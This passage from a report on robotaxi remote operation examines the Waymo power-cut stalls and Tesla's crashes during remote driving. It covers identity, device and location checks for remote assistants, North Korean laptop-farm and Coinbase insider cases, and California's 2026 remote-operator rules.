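The delays also affected the telephone line Waymo provides for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold, once for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a company representative concedes that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". According to a summary of the March hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo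 and city officials agreed that emergency crews were having to move disabled robotaxis too often.

The surge in requests is Waymo's own explanation for the delays, but the dispatchers' long waits are consistent with it. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That is a fair description of the staffing, but the software's design also contributed. Engineers had programmed the cars to seek confirmation at some dark signals, and a large power cut darkens hundreds at once. Jain himself named the system's "cautious approach" to these junctions as part of the problem.

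If a company kept enough assistants on duty for a citywide power cut, most of them would be idle on a normal day. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot, told Axios that people who supervise many military drones can become bored and less alert when things are quiet, and overwhelmed when they are busy. She expects robotaxi monitors to be overwhelmed in emergencies too.

### Crashes while a person was driving remotely

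Tesla's reports to NHTSA describe a more direct kind of failure, in which a remote driver steered the car into something. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the company's short accounts of the fence and barricade crashes. In the fence crash, the car had stopped on the right side of a street when the remote driver took over, turned left towards the opposite side and mounted the kerb. The safety monitor in the car had minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. In the barricade crash, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver took over while the car was stationary and drove straight ahead into the barricade at 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre.

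In the Houston crash, the car was already on a grassy slope when it hit the tree stump, and the remote operator was still trying to recover it, according to the report that Electrek quotes.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published in the newsletter Motorhead (2026), reports five such crashes by late November 2026. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the remote driver took over. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover. Two of the five reports do not mark a remote operator in the field for driver type, so a count based on that field alone would miss them.

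Motorhead found no description of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, as one would expect, since neither company allows it. The reports show that the two companies have avoided crashes caused by remote driving, but not that their remote assistants make fewer mistakes than Tesla's.

Tesla's reports on the fence and the barricade do not describe what the remote drivers could see, how long they had been working or how good the connection was. Tesla also gave Markey no latency figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres in that time. That delay might explain a scrape against a barricade, but it is a poor explanation for driving across a street and over a kerb into a fence. The same delay hardly matters at 2 mph, when the car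 travels less than 30 centimetres. Tesla called the Houston stump "hidden" in its report, which suggests that the driver could not see it.

The design of the controls is another possible cause. Cummings told Axios that some companies operate autonomous shuttles with ordinary video game controllers. These can cause mode confusion, in which a person misunderstands the machine's state and so what it will do next. She named this as a factor in a shuttle crash in Orlando. Tesla's accounts of the fence and the barricade do not mention what controls the remote drivers used, so they neither support nor rule out this explanation.

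### Would the four controls have prevented these failures?

Identity checks would probably have made no difference. Nothing in the NTSB's account, Waymo's explanation of the power cut or Tesla's crash reports suggests that an impostor was involved.

A rule requiring remote operators to work in the United States would not have prevented the school bus incident, because the assistant was in Michigan. It also would not have prevented the Tesla crashes if the remote drivers were at the two American sites Tesla described to Markey. Whether location mattered in the power cut is more contentious. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* quotes San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for what happened.

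Jain is probably right about the connection. The average one-way latency to Waymo's Philippine centres is 250 milliseconds, a tenth of a second longer than to its American ones, while the cars were stopped for minutes. A rule requiring assistants to work in the United States could even have made the queue longer, because Waymo would have needed to replace its Philippine assistants, about half the total, just to answer requests at the same rate. Mahmood had better reason to ask about the number of operators, since Waymo itself said that requests arrived faster than its staff could answer them.

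Credentials were more likely to prevent the individual mistakes. The assistant in Michigan had presumably passed Waymo's certification test for this type of question, but a harder test, with recordings of buses partly hidden by traffic, might have revealed a weakness. For Tesla's remote drivers, a test of low-speed manoeuvres using the car's cameras would be more relevant than a driving licence, although no test would help a driver avoid a stump that the cameras do not show.

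Waymo certifies staff separately for each type of request. This prevents untrained people from giving bad advice, but it also limits how many can help in a surge, which may have been a constraint during the power cut. Before the next emergency, the company could train more staff to confirm dark traffic signals.

Workstation security would not have helped either, unless someone had tampered with the equipment, and there is no sign of that. An approved, uninfected computer can still display a confusing question or a poor picture. For the school bus and the Tesla crashes, the evidence points to interface design or training but does not show which mattered more. For the power cut, it points to staffing and to how often the cars sent requests for help.

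These failures apparently involved no malice, so they are a poor test of controls meant to stop impostors and intruders. Markey's office warns of cybersecurity risks at overseas centres, but its report gives no example of an attack on a robotaxi fleet through an impostor or a hijacked workstation. Such an attack could be hard to recognise from a crash report. For example, Tesla's account of the fence crash does not identify the remote driver or explain the left turn, and it could have been the same if an impostor had been driving.

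## Checking the person, the computer and the place, step by step

Anyone who wanted to deliberately send a car a false answer would first have to get past a series of checks. May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo each described parts of their series to Senator Markey, but no company described all of it. The following example is invented and combines those parts. Elena applies to become a remote assistant for a robotaxi company with an operations centre in Dallas. Some months later, she answers a car's request and the car acts on her answer. In between, the company has to establish who she is, which computer she is using and where she is.

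### Who is applying

The first check is identity proofing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, sets out how to do it in its standard SP 800-63-4. According to NIST, federal agencies must follow the standard, while private companies may choose to use it.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides identity proofing into three steps. First, the company collects enough information to single out one person. Second, it checks that the person's documents are genuine and that their details match reliable records. Third, it checks that the documents belong to whoever is presenting them. A stolen passport could pass the first two steps, because it is a real document about a real person, but should fail the third.

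The standard grades proofing and login separately, each on three levels.

| Level | Proofing | Aims to stop | Login | Aims to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of identity evidence, online or in person; face comparison optional | Mass automated sign-ups, invented people, use of leaked personal details | One factor, such as a password | Simple attacks on passwords |
| 2 | Two pieces of evidence, or one with the issuer's digital signature; online or in person | Basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception | Two factors, such as a password and a one-time code; a phishing-resistant option must be available | Use of a stolen password alone |
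| 3 | The same evidence, but on site with a trained agent; the company keeps a biometric sample | Advanced forgery, theft and deception; later denial | A key in protected hardware, plus a password, PIN or biometric | Phishing, copying of the key, theft of secrets from the login server |

At level 2, the company can do everything online, and may confirm that Elena's documents are hers by mailing a code to her home. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* warns that relatives and close associates could intercept the code. At level 3, Elena has to come to a site the company controls. An agent compares her face with her document and takes a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, while checking for putty or glue. The agent may watch over video, but Elena then has to use the company's kiosk and camera, which makes a deepfake much harder than on her own laptop.

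NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* recommends choosing a level by working out what an intruder could do with each type of account. Its examples include the controls of a power plant and a water-treatment works, where technicians and auditors count as separate groups. A robotaxi company could likewise separate assistants who check for litter on the back seat from those who tell a car that the road is clear. An impostor in the second group could contribute to a serious crash, which suggests level 3 for both proofing and login. But assistants move on to harder requests as they gain experience, so proofing everyone at level 3 on their first visit to the centre would probably be simpler. May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo did not tell Markey which level their checks would meet.

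Even level 3 depends on the agent being honest. Temoshok and colleagues leave insider attacks on the proofing process to ordinary security controls, such as independent audits.

The company next checks Elena's licence and her criminal and driving records. It searches under the name established by proofing, so these checks can't be more reliable than the proofing. If another woman, Carla, had applied with Elena's stolen documents, the search would have returned Elena's clean record. Waymo repeats its driving-record checks during employment, which would reveal a new conviction of Elena's but not Carla's real name.

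### The hardware key and the login

Elena now receives a hardware key, a small device with a secret number that never leaves its chip. The company stores a matching public number, which it can use to check the key's signatures but not to produce them. At proofing level 3, an agent gives Elena the key on site, or the company compares her biometric with the stored sample before registering the key. At level 2, the company may post the key to her, but the recipient must still return a code or match a biometric.

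When Elena logs in, the company's server sends a random number. She unlocks the key with a PIN or fingerprint, and the key signs the random number together with the web address that requested it. The server accepts the signature only if the random number and address are correct and the signature matches Elena's public number. If a fake login page tricks her, the signature covers the wrong address, so the server rejects it. A six-digit code from her phone has no address attached, so the thief could type it into the real page.

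May Mobility does not say what second factor its login uses. If it is a phone code rather than the kind of hardware Tesla and Waymo use, the login would meet level 2 but not level 3.

A strong login shows that the person logging in is the same person who enrolled, which is how NIST describes its purpose, but it can't show that the company enrolled the right person. If Carla got the job with Elena's documents and received the key, she would pass every login for years. Replacing her password with a hardware key would only make it harder for anyone else to take over her false account.

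Login is also weak against deliberate sharing. NIST acknowledges that its levels are not meant to stop people who willingly hand over their login secrets, and that very few technical controls can. Elena could lend her key and PIN to her sister, as some remote workers have lent out their accounts. A fingerprint reader would not necessarily stop this, because NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for every user, and Elena could choose a PIN. A supervisor who knew Elena would notice the sister immediately.

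### The door and the computer

Elena opens the centre's door with a badge before she logs in. Software can compare the door and login records and raise an alarm if her account is active while her badge is outside. The NIST guidelines do not specifically cover doors, so a company that follows them has to design this check itself.

The company also needs to know which computer Elena is using and whether anyone has tampered with it. A secret key in the computer's chip can identify the computer in the same way that Elena's hardware key identifies her. Waymo describes this kind of check, in which company devices authenticate themselves cryptographically to the network, and says it also manages and monitors the devices.

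Device attestation checks that the operator's computer is running approved software. As the computer starts up, a security chip records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs. The company's server sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the record. The server compares the record with a list of approved software and refuses the connection if they differ. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old, clean record.

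Attestation is good evidence that an approved machine started with approved software. It does not rule out a later attack on a flaw in that software, and it does not show who is at the keyboard. May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo did not mention attestation in their replies to Markey. The NIST guidelines discuss it mainly as a way to check what kind of login key a user is registering. They recommend it for federal agencies' internal systems and leave it optional elsewhere.

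Other measures protect the computer after it starts. May Mobility blocks general web browsing, which removes one way for malicious software to get in. The company also runs antivirus and threat-detection software on its remote assistance servers and keeps them patched.

### From Elena's answer to the car's movement

Elena's account opens only the tools she has qualified to use, as at Waymo. She also can't choose which car she connects to. Tesla says its operators connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns it to them. This restriction makes a targeted attack harder. If 70 assistants are on duty and the software assigns requests at random, a bribed assistant has a 1-in-70 chance of receiving any particular request.

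Suppose a parked lorry blocks a car's lane, and the car requests confirmation that it may cross the centre line. Elena answers "yes". Her answer should identify the car and the request, and expire after a few seconds. Otherwise, an attacker could record a correct "yes" and replay it later, when a bus is coming the other way. May Mobility says its system blocks expired and unauthorised commands.

The answer travels over an encrypted connection. On an ordinary secure website, only the site must prove its identity. It presents a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for the site's public number, and then proves that it holds the matching secret. Mutual certificate authentication requires both sides to do this. May Mobility requires it for connections to its vehicles, and Waymo also describes its connections as mutually authenticated. Mutual authentication verifies that a company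 machine is connected to a company car, but not that Elena is at the keyboard or that her answer is true.

Mutual authentication protects a single connection, which may not run all the way from Elena's desk to the car. If her answer passes through a central server, the car checks only the server's certificate, so an intruder who controlled that server could invent answers. Elena's workstation could guard against this by signing each answer with its own key. The car could then check the signature whatever route the answer took. May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo do not mention signatures on individual answers.

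Before moving, the car checks where the answer came from and whether it has expired, and compares the suggestion with its own sensor data. The wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin would presumably have passed all the security checks, because an authorised person sent it.

Finally, the system logs the exchange. Aurora links each recorded session to the assistant's user ID, while May Mobility adds every proposal to the vehicle's log and records assistants' screens throughout their shifts. After a session ends, May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streamed to the assistant, so the screen recording may be the best evidence of what the person saw, including whether a picture had frozen. The log is also only as reliable as the original proofing, so if Carla gave the answer, the log would attribute it to Elena.

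### Whether vehicle security rules reach the desk

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. A manufacturer needs a system for managing cyber risks from the development of a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type goes out of use. An authority certifies the system for up to three years, and the manufacturer must report on attacks and its defences at least once a year.

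ISO/SAE 21434 is an international engineering standard on the same subject. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, notes that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to the standard. *UN R155 compliance*, from VicOne, a company that sells vehicle security products, says a management system based on the standard covers governance, risk, suppliers, monitoring and incident response.

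The regulation covers the control link in general terms. Manufacturers must assess how a vehicle interacts with external systems, protect it against the risks they find, and be able to detect and investigate attacks. The threats they must consider include staff who abuse their privileges on the servers that support vehicles, and intruders who plug USB sticks into those servers. Manufacturers must also consider protections for computer systems outside the vehicle and show how they manage their dependence on contracted service providers.

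The regulation therefore applies to Elena's workstation only through the manufacturer. It puts no direct duty on a separate company that employs her or a vendor that runs the centre. If her employer adds its own driving system to another firm's cars, the carmaker may have little influence over her workstation. That could change, since a UN task force considered proposals on the remote operation of automated driving systems in April 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

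Tesla told Markey that it designs, builds and maintains its vehicles under a security framework certified to ISO 21434. The certificate is evidence about how Tesla manages risks to its cars, but it does not show that anyone inspected the operators' computers in Austin and Palo Alto.

### Evidence of where Elena is

A company that has to keep its remote operators in one country can draw on several kinds of evidence.

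| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where a connection appears to join the internet | A relay can make a foreign connection look local |
| Satellite position | Where a receiver reports that it is | Software can supply false coordinates, and the receiver may not be with Elena |
| Badge record | Which badge opened which door, and when | Elena can lend her badge |
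| Inspection | Who is at the desks that day | Other people may do the work on other days |
| Signal timing | The greatest possible distance to the computer that replied | Somebody farther away may be controlling that computer |

Under NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, an unexpected location or network address may justify extra checks, but neither a location nor an address can replace a login factor.

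Signal timing is harder to fake than a network address because it relies on the speed of light. A server in Dallas sends a random number to Elena's workstation, whose chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the greatest possible distance to the computer is:

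(10 ms × 200 km/ms) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Cables bend, and network equipment and the chip add delay, so the computer is usually much closer than the reply time alone suggests. A cheat can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the computer is near, but a slow one is poor evidence that it is far away.

The method works only if three conditions hold. The number has to be unpredictable, or a distant computer could send its reply early. The chip's key has to be impossible to copy, or a second machine in Dallas could reply on behalf of one abroad. The signal has to travel by fibre, because radio signals are faster, covering about 300 km per millisecond through air. If a cheat could use a radio link, the safe distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply is 1,500 km.

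A 10-millisecond reply shows only that Elena's computer is within 1,000 km of Dallas, which is not precise enough for many location rules. Monterrey, Mexico, is about 850 km from Dallas, so the reply would not prove that the computer was in the United States. A reply within 2 milliseconds would put it within 200 km of Dallas and rule Mexico out. But many security chips take longer than that just to produce a signature, so the company would need faster hardware.

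The delays that companies already measure on their video links can't show where an operator is. Waymo reports a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres. At 200 km per millisecond, a signal could travel 30,000 km in that time, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Waymo also says that its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart, so distance evidently accounts for little of the delay.

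Timing also locates the computer, not the person using it. Elena could be in another country, working the Dallas machine through remote-control software. The extra delay would be hard to spot because people's reaction times vary by more. To establish where Elena is, the company needs evidence from the room, such as a badge record, an attested computer that stays at its desk, and a supervisor who sees her using it. An impostor abroad would then need help from somebody inside the centre.

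### A controlled centre or a spare room

All seven companies said their remote assistants worked from centres or company premises. Many of the checks would still work if Elena worked from home. The company could give her an approved computer and a hardware key, limit her tools, authenticate the connection and record her screen.

Working from home would remove the protection of the locked door and the colleagues behind it. At May Mobility, managers observe assistants during live shifts. In Elena's spare room, nobody would notice if her sister took over, if she photographed the screen, or if a man stood beside her and told her what to type. A webcam might catch the sister, but the man could stay out of view, and the camera would also film Elena's home and family.

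Home working does help in emergencies. A fire or power cut can empty a centre, and off-duty staff could start work from home without travelling. A second centre gives some of the same protection. Zoox runs several centres so that work can continue during an emergency at one of them. It can also transfer sessions between them or reduce the number of robotaxis in service when its staff are too busy. A company that wanted home workers in reserve could restrict them to low-risk requests, such as checking whether a car is empty, and leave the harder ones to people at the centre.

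### What the checks cost

Level 3 proofing requires the company to keep a sample of Elena's biometrics, and she can't change her fingerprints if a thief steals the sample. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect such data, and people can sue for $1,000 or more for violations. European law prohibits using biometrics to identify people unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. For everyday logins, the company can reduce the risk by having the hardware key check the fingerprint itself, so that no copy reaches a central server. NIST prefers this method, but the company must still store the original sample for level 3.

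The checks also subject honest staff to a lot of surveillance, from screen recording to software that detects inattention. Waymo assesses assistants' cognitive overload and mental health as part of its fatigue management programme. Staff who fear for their jobs may hide their tiredness, which would make the monitoring less useful. Aurora tries to avoid this by prohibiting retaliation against anyone who reports fatigue.

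Lockouts are a more immediate danger to road users. At login level 3, NIST limits a session to 12 hours and recommends ending it after 15 minutes without activity. Under the 12-hour limit, an Aurora assistant on a 12-hour shift who logged in five minutes early would have to log in again five minutes before the shift ended. The idle limit could cause more trouble, because on a quiet night the system might log out many assistants shortly before a power cut knocked out the city's traffic lights. Logging back in takes seconds with a working key, but an assistant who has lost hers may be unable to work until someone replaces it. A centre can replace it faster because a supervisor can check her identity in person.

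An attacker could also lock out assistants by entering wrong passwords. NIST requires a login method to stop working after at most 100 consecutive failures, and companies can set a lower limit. If the login server failed, nobody could answer requests, and cars might wait in the road as they did in San Francisco.

Companies can prepare by registering two keys for each assistant, as NIST recommends, and by running login servers in separate places. The 15-minute idle limit is only a recommendation, so a supervisor could extend it during an emergency. That would be much safer than a shared emergency password, which would let anyone who learned it answer requests from the whole fleet.

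## False identities and bribed contractors in remote work

Remote office jobs provide evidence of how identity and location checks perform against people determined to defeat them, which the robotaxi failures could not. North Korea has placed workers under false names in hundreds of American companies, and criminals have bribed genuine support staff to copy customer data. None of these cases involved robot or vehicle operators, but the employers relied on similar checks, including identity documents, background searches, interviews and company-issued computers.

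### North Korean workers in American jobs

According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), North Korea directs thousands of people who apply for remote technology jobs at Western companies. Its government takes an estimated 85–90% of their pay. The workers usually do the jobs they were hired for, though some also steal data or cryptocurrency.

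Many of the employers want staff in the United States, so the workers pay Americans to help them. A helper receives the laptop that the employer sends the worker, keeps it running at home, and lets the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a home that hosts these laptops a "laptop farm".

| Case | Employers | Stolen identities | Money generated | American helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
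| Christina Chapman, Arizona | 309 American, 2 international | 68 | Over $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | Over 100 | Over 80 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Ohio indictment, October 2026 | Over 70 | Number not given | About $3 million | Two arrested and charged |

Investigators found more than 90 laptops when they searched Chapman's home in October 2023, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She had labelled each with the matching company and false name. She had also sent 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The deceived employers included an American carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer.

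The Wang case was part of a nationwide action the Justice Department announced in mid-2025. Investigators had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers. The two men in the Wang case had set up shell companies to make the workers look like staff of legitimate American businesses. One person overseas used the scheme to take export-controlled military data from a Californian defence contractor. A judge sentenced both men in April 2026. The department said in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* that eight other defendants were still at large.

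In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, along with raids and other action at more than 40 homes in Texas. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) presents the charges and raids as one operation, but the department attributes the $3 million to the scheme in the Ohio indictment. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the department did not reply when Greig asked whether that scheme was linked to the Texas homes.

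The farms seem to be getting smaller. Chapman had over 90 laptops in one house. Searches of eight sites in October 2024 recovered about nine devices per site, and searches of 21 sites in June 2025 recovered between six and seven laptops per site. In Texas, the average was below five devices per home. These sites are not a random sample, but the trend fits the FBI's report that workers now spread their laptops over more homes, so that losing one home does less damage.

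### Why the checks failed

In all three cases, the identity checks failed first, as did any background search under the stolen name. The location checks then failed because the laptop really was in the United States. It had an American network address, and a signal-timing test would also have located it correctly.

A physical search of the building where the laptop was eventually worked. The security company CrowdStrike also helped in 2026 by monitoring its customers' networks for signs of these workers and cooperating with the FBI.

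WYSU (2025) reports that Chapman's associates also tried and failed to get jobs at two federal agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. Federal vetting may have stopped them, but the published accounts do not explain why they failed.

Stricter identity proofing would catch many stolen identities, but it is much less effective when the identity's owner cooperates. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker, in cases where some helpers had supplied their own identities. The FBI says workers now also pay Americans to attend interviews, give urine samples and submit fingerprints. Such a helper could pass even the strictest proofing, in person and with genuine documents, and then let somebody else do the work.

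A familiar face on a video call is also poor evidence of identity. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes a different scheme, in which hackers played recordings of earlier victims in fake video meetings. The targets thought they knew the person on the call and followed instructions that installed malicious software. The hackers stole more than $400 million in 18 months. A supervisor who checks on a remote worker only by video could be fooled in a similar way.

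### An impostor who hurried and two who waited

KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer in 2024. Sjouwerman (2024), in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, explains that the worker passed four video interviews, a background check and a reference check. The interviewers confirmed that he matched the photograph on his application, but this showed only that the same person appeared each time, because he had supplied the photograph, which was a stock picture altered with AI.

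At 9:55 p.m. on July 15, software on his new laptop alerted KnowBe4's security staff to suspicious activity. When they contacted him, he said he was fixing a problem with his router, declined a call and then stopped replying. The staff isolated the laptop at about 10:20 p.m. KnowBe4 says it lost no data, partly because new recruits had no access to its live systems.

Monitoring and restricted access worked after the hiring checks had failed, but this impostor was easy to detect because he loaded malicious software as soon as he had the laptop. The monitoring software would have had much less to detect if he had quietly written code for a year.

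Two North Koreans waited months before stealing from their employers, according to an indictment in Georgia that was part of the 2025 action. One joined an Atlanta blockchain company in about December 2020 and stole about $740,000 roughly 15 months later. The other joined a Serbian cryptocurrency company in about May 2021 and stole about $175,000 roughly nine months later. Both had eventually received projects that gave them access to their employers' funds. The man at the Serbian company had also recommended another impostor, whom the company hired.

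Restrictions on new staff would not have stopped either man, because their employers had come to trust them. The thief at the Atlanta company changed the code of two programs that controlled its cryptocurrency, so requiring a second person to approve such changes might have prevented the theft. A robotaxi company that gives assistants harder requests as they gain experience is also vulnerable to someone who waits until they are trusted.

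### Combining several weak checks

The FBI advises that no single sign reliably identifies these workers. It recommends "identity in depth", in which a company keeps checking workers throughout their employment and investigates when several minor signs appear together. It also warns that aggressive screening could harm many honest applicants.

Suppose a hypothetical company receives 10,000 job applications, 50 of them from impostors. A check that flags 90% of impostors and 2% of honest applicants would flag 45 impostors and 199 honest people, so about four in five of the people flagged would be innocent. If the company rejected only those who also failed a second, independent check with the same error rates, it would reject about 40 impostors and four honest people, but about ten impostors would get through.

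Checks on applicants are rarely independent in practice, because one innocent cause can raise several warning signs. Someone who has recently moved, for example, may have both an inconsistent address and an unusual place to send a laptop. The FBI therefore recommends a substantive review of suspicious cases. It also cautions against filtering out names associated with the scheme, because the real owners of stolen identities may need jobs too.

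### The bribed support staff at Coinbase

Identity checks do not stop a genuine employee from taking a bribe. In May 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid some of its overseas support staff to copy customer data. The criminals wanted to phone customers, pose as Coinbase, and trick them into handing over their cryptocurrency.

The stolen data included names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. It covered 69,461 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The criminals then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, and offered a reward of the same amount for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. In a regulatory filing, Coinbase (2025) estimated that repairs and repayments to customers would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

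In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's monitoring systems caught individual staff looking at customer data without a business reason, and the company dismissed them. But it recognised the incidents as one campaign only after the criminals' email arrived on May 11. Coinbase's notice to the state of Maine dates the breach to December 26, 2024, about four and a half months earlier.

Limits on access worked better. The support staff could not see passwords or move customers' money, so bribing them did not give the criminals direct control of any account. The criminals still got some money by deceiving customers, who did control their accounts. Similarly, a remote assistant who cannot steer a car could still mislead it with false information.

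The bribes may have been cheap, since the newsletter writer Molly White says the support staff reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. Fortune (2025) reports that customers sued TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, for negligence over the breach. TaskUs called the claims baseless. An unnamed person familiar with the breach told Fortune that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully.

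In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), Coinbase promised stronger monitoring at all its sites, simulated insider attacks and extra identity checks before large withdrawals from flagged accounts. It also said it would open a support centre in the United States. Moving work there may raise the price of a bribe and make prosecution easier, but staff there can still be corrupted. In the Wang case, six American helpers received a total of at least $696,000 over nearly four years, an average of at least $116,000 each. Prosecution abroad is also possible. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

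### Limiting what a bribed assistant could do

A robotaxi company can likewise limit each assistant's tools, but an assistant has to answer questions to be useful. For the most dangerous questions, the company could require two people to give the same answer independently.

Suppose 70 assistants are on duty, two of them have taken bribes, and software picks two people at random for each dangerous question. The number of possible pairs is:

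(70 × 69) ÷ 2 = 2,415

The chance that both bribed assistants receive a particular question is therefore 1 in 2,415. That is good protection for a particular car at a particular moment but weaker protection for the fleet, because at 100 such questions an hour, both would receive the same question about once every 24 hours.

Software can make those occasions hard to exploit by hiding who the second person is. A bribed assistant would then not know when it was safe to lie, and a false answer would usually conflict with an honest colleague's. The company could also draw the second person from another centre, so that two bribed colleagues at the same site could never approve each other's answers. Second opinions do take more staff time and make waits longer.

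Monitoring is harder for remote assistance than it was at Coinbase, where staff gave themselves away by opening records they had no reason to see. A bribed remote assistant would only have to give a false answer to a question the software had assigned, and the company would have to compare the answer with the video to find the lie. If it reviewed a random 2% of answers, it would have a 98% chance of missing a single false one. Even if it caught the false answer, the car would probably have moved by then.

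### How far the lesson applies to supervised centres

Security Boulevard's *North Korea Remote Worker Scam Goes Global, Expands Target Industries* (2025) quotes a warning that North Korea will target any job where the application, interview and work can all be done remotely. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports that the scheme has already spread from technology jobs to healthcare and sales. It also extends beyond the United States, and Google Cloud found workers using helpers in Europe to get past identity checks.

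Operators in a supervised centre cannot work off site, which makes it harder for someone to work under a false identity. A helper could stand in for that person at an interview or fingerprint check, but would then have to come to the centre for every shift and do the job in front of colleagues. The work computer also stays at the centre, so an accomplice cannot keep it at home for someone else to use remotely.

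An impostor who lives nearby could still come to the centre in person, as Carla could with Elena's documents. Careful identity checks at hiring remain the main defence.

Outside vendors add another risk, because the operating company may never meet the people it relies on. The FBI (2025) warns that helpers have set up front businesses that claim to supply short-term technical workers. An operating company should therefore check the vendor's owners and premises as well as its staff. Waymo puts its own supervisors alongside those of its Philippine vendors, which gives it a better chance of noticing a substitution.

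Detecting a false identity early also matters more for a robotaxi centre than for an employer of remote programmers. The three American schemes brought in roughly $50,000 per employer, well under a year's pay for a typical software engineer. Many of the jobs probably lasted for months, though part-time contracts could produce the same average. An employer that discovers after three months that a programmer used a false identity may have lost some salary and data, but a hostile remote assistant could cause a crash on the first shift with live requests.

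North Korean workers also have different motives from attackers. They mostly want to keep earning, which gives them a reason to do the job well and avoid attention. Their success shows that impostors can get past the checks, but it is poor evidence of how many people would want to attack a fleet of cars.

Supervision is least effective against bribery. The Coinbase staff worked at the company's overseas support locations, and criminals still recruited them. A supervisor might notice an assistant photographing customer records. But if a bribed assistant told a car that the road was clear, a supervisor who was watching would have to study the same video to know that the answer was false.

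## California's 2026 rules on qualifications and training

Until 2026, companies set most of the standards for remote operators on American roads. On April 28, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations that require a driving licence and training for anyone who assists or remotely drives an autonomous vehicle in the state. The department's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the details, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services.

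### Who counts as a remote driver

The regulations define a remote driver as a person outside the driver's seat who carries out "real time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task". The definition also covers bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition after a failure, and it lists braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear as examples of remote driving.

A remote assistant can give a vehicle information or advice to help it continue a trip when it encounters a situation it can't handle, or alert the driving system that it needs to stop safely. Assistants can also give the vehicle revised goals or tasks, but the definition excludes remote driving.

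Companies objected that the requirements the California DMV first proposed did not match industry standards for the two roles, and the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency changed both definitions to follow SAE's J3016. The dispute between Koopman and the companies over whether an assistant who classifies objects for a car is driving it therefore applies to California's rules too. The companies could point out that the definition's examples are all physical controls. The answer matters in California because remote drivers, unlike assistants, need a state permit and a clean driving record.

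California also requires companies to let remote assistants bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, which goes beyond giving advice. This is useful near a fire or a crash, but a bribed assistant could use it to block a road. Aurora, whose trucks accept no remote braking, could presumably comply by having the truck stop itself when an assistant requests it.

### Requirements for each role

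| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle; held for the previous three years | Valid |
| Foreign licence | Accepted | Accepted |
| Driving record | At most one violation point; no at-fault crash causing injury or death; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Driving system, escalation and tools; certification for each type of task | Driving system, escalation and tools; certification for each type of request |
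| Company's records | Name, licence number, issuing jurisdiction, certified tasks | Name, licence number, issuing jurisdiction, certified requests |
| Individual state permit | Required | Not required |
| Limits on hours | Heavy-duty commercial vehicles only | None |
| Drug and alcohol testing | Some heavy-duty commercial vehicles | None |
| Place of work | No rule | No rule |

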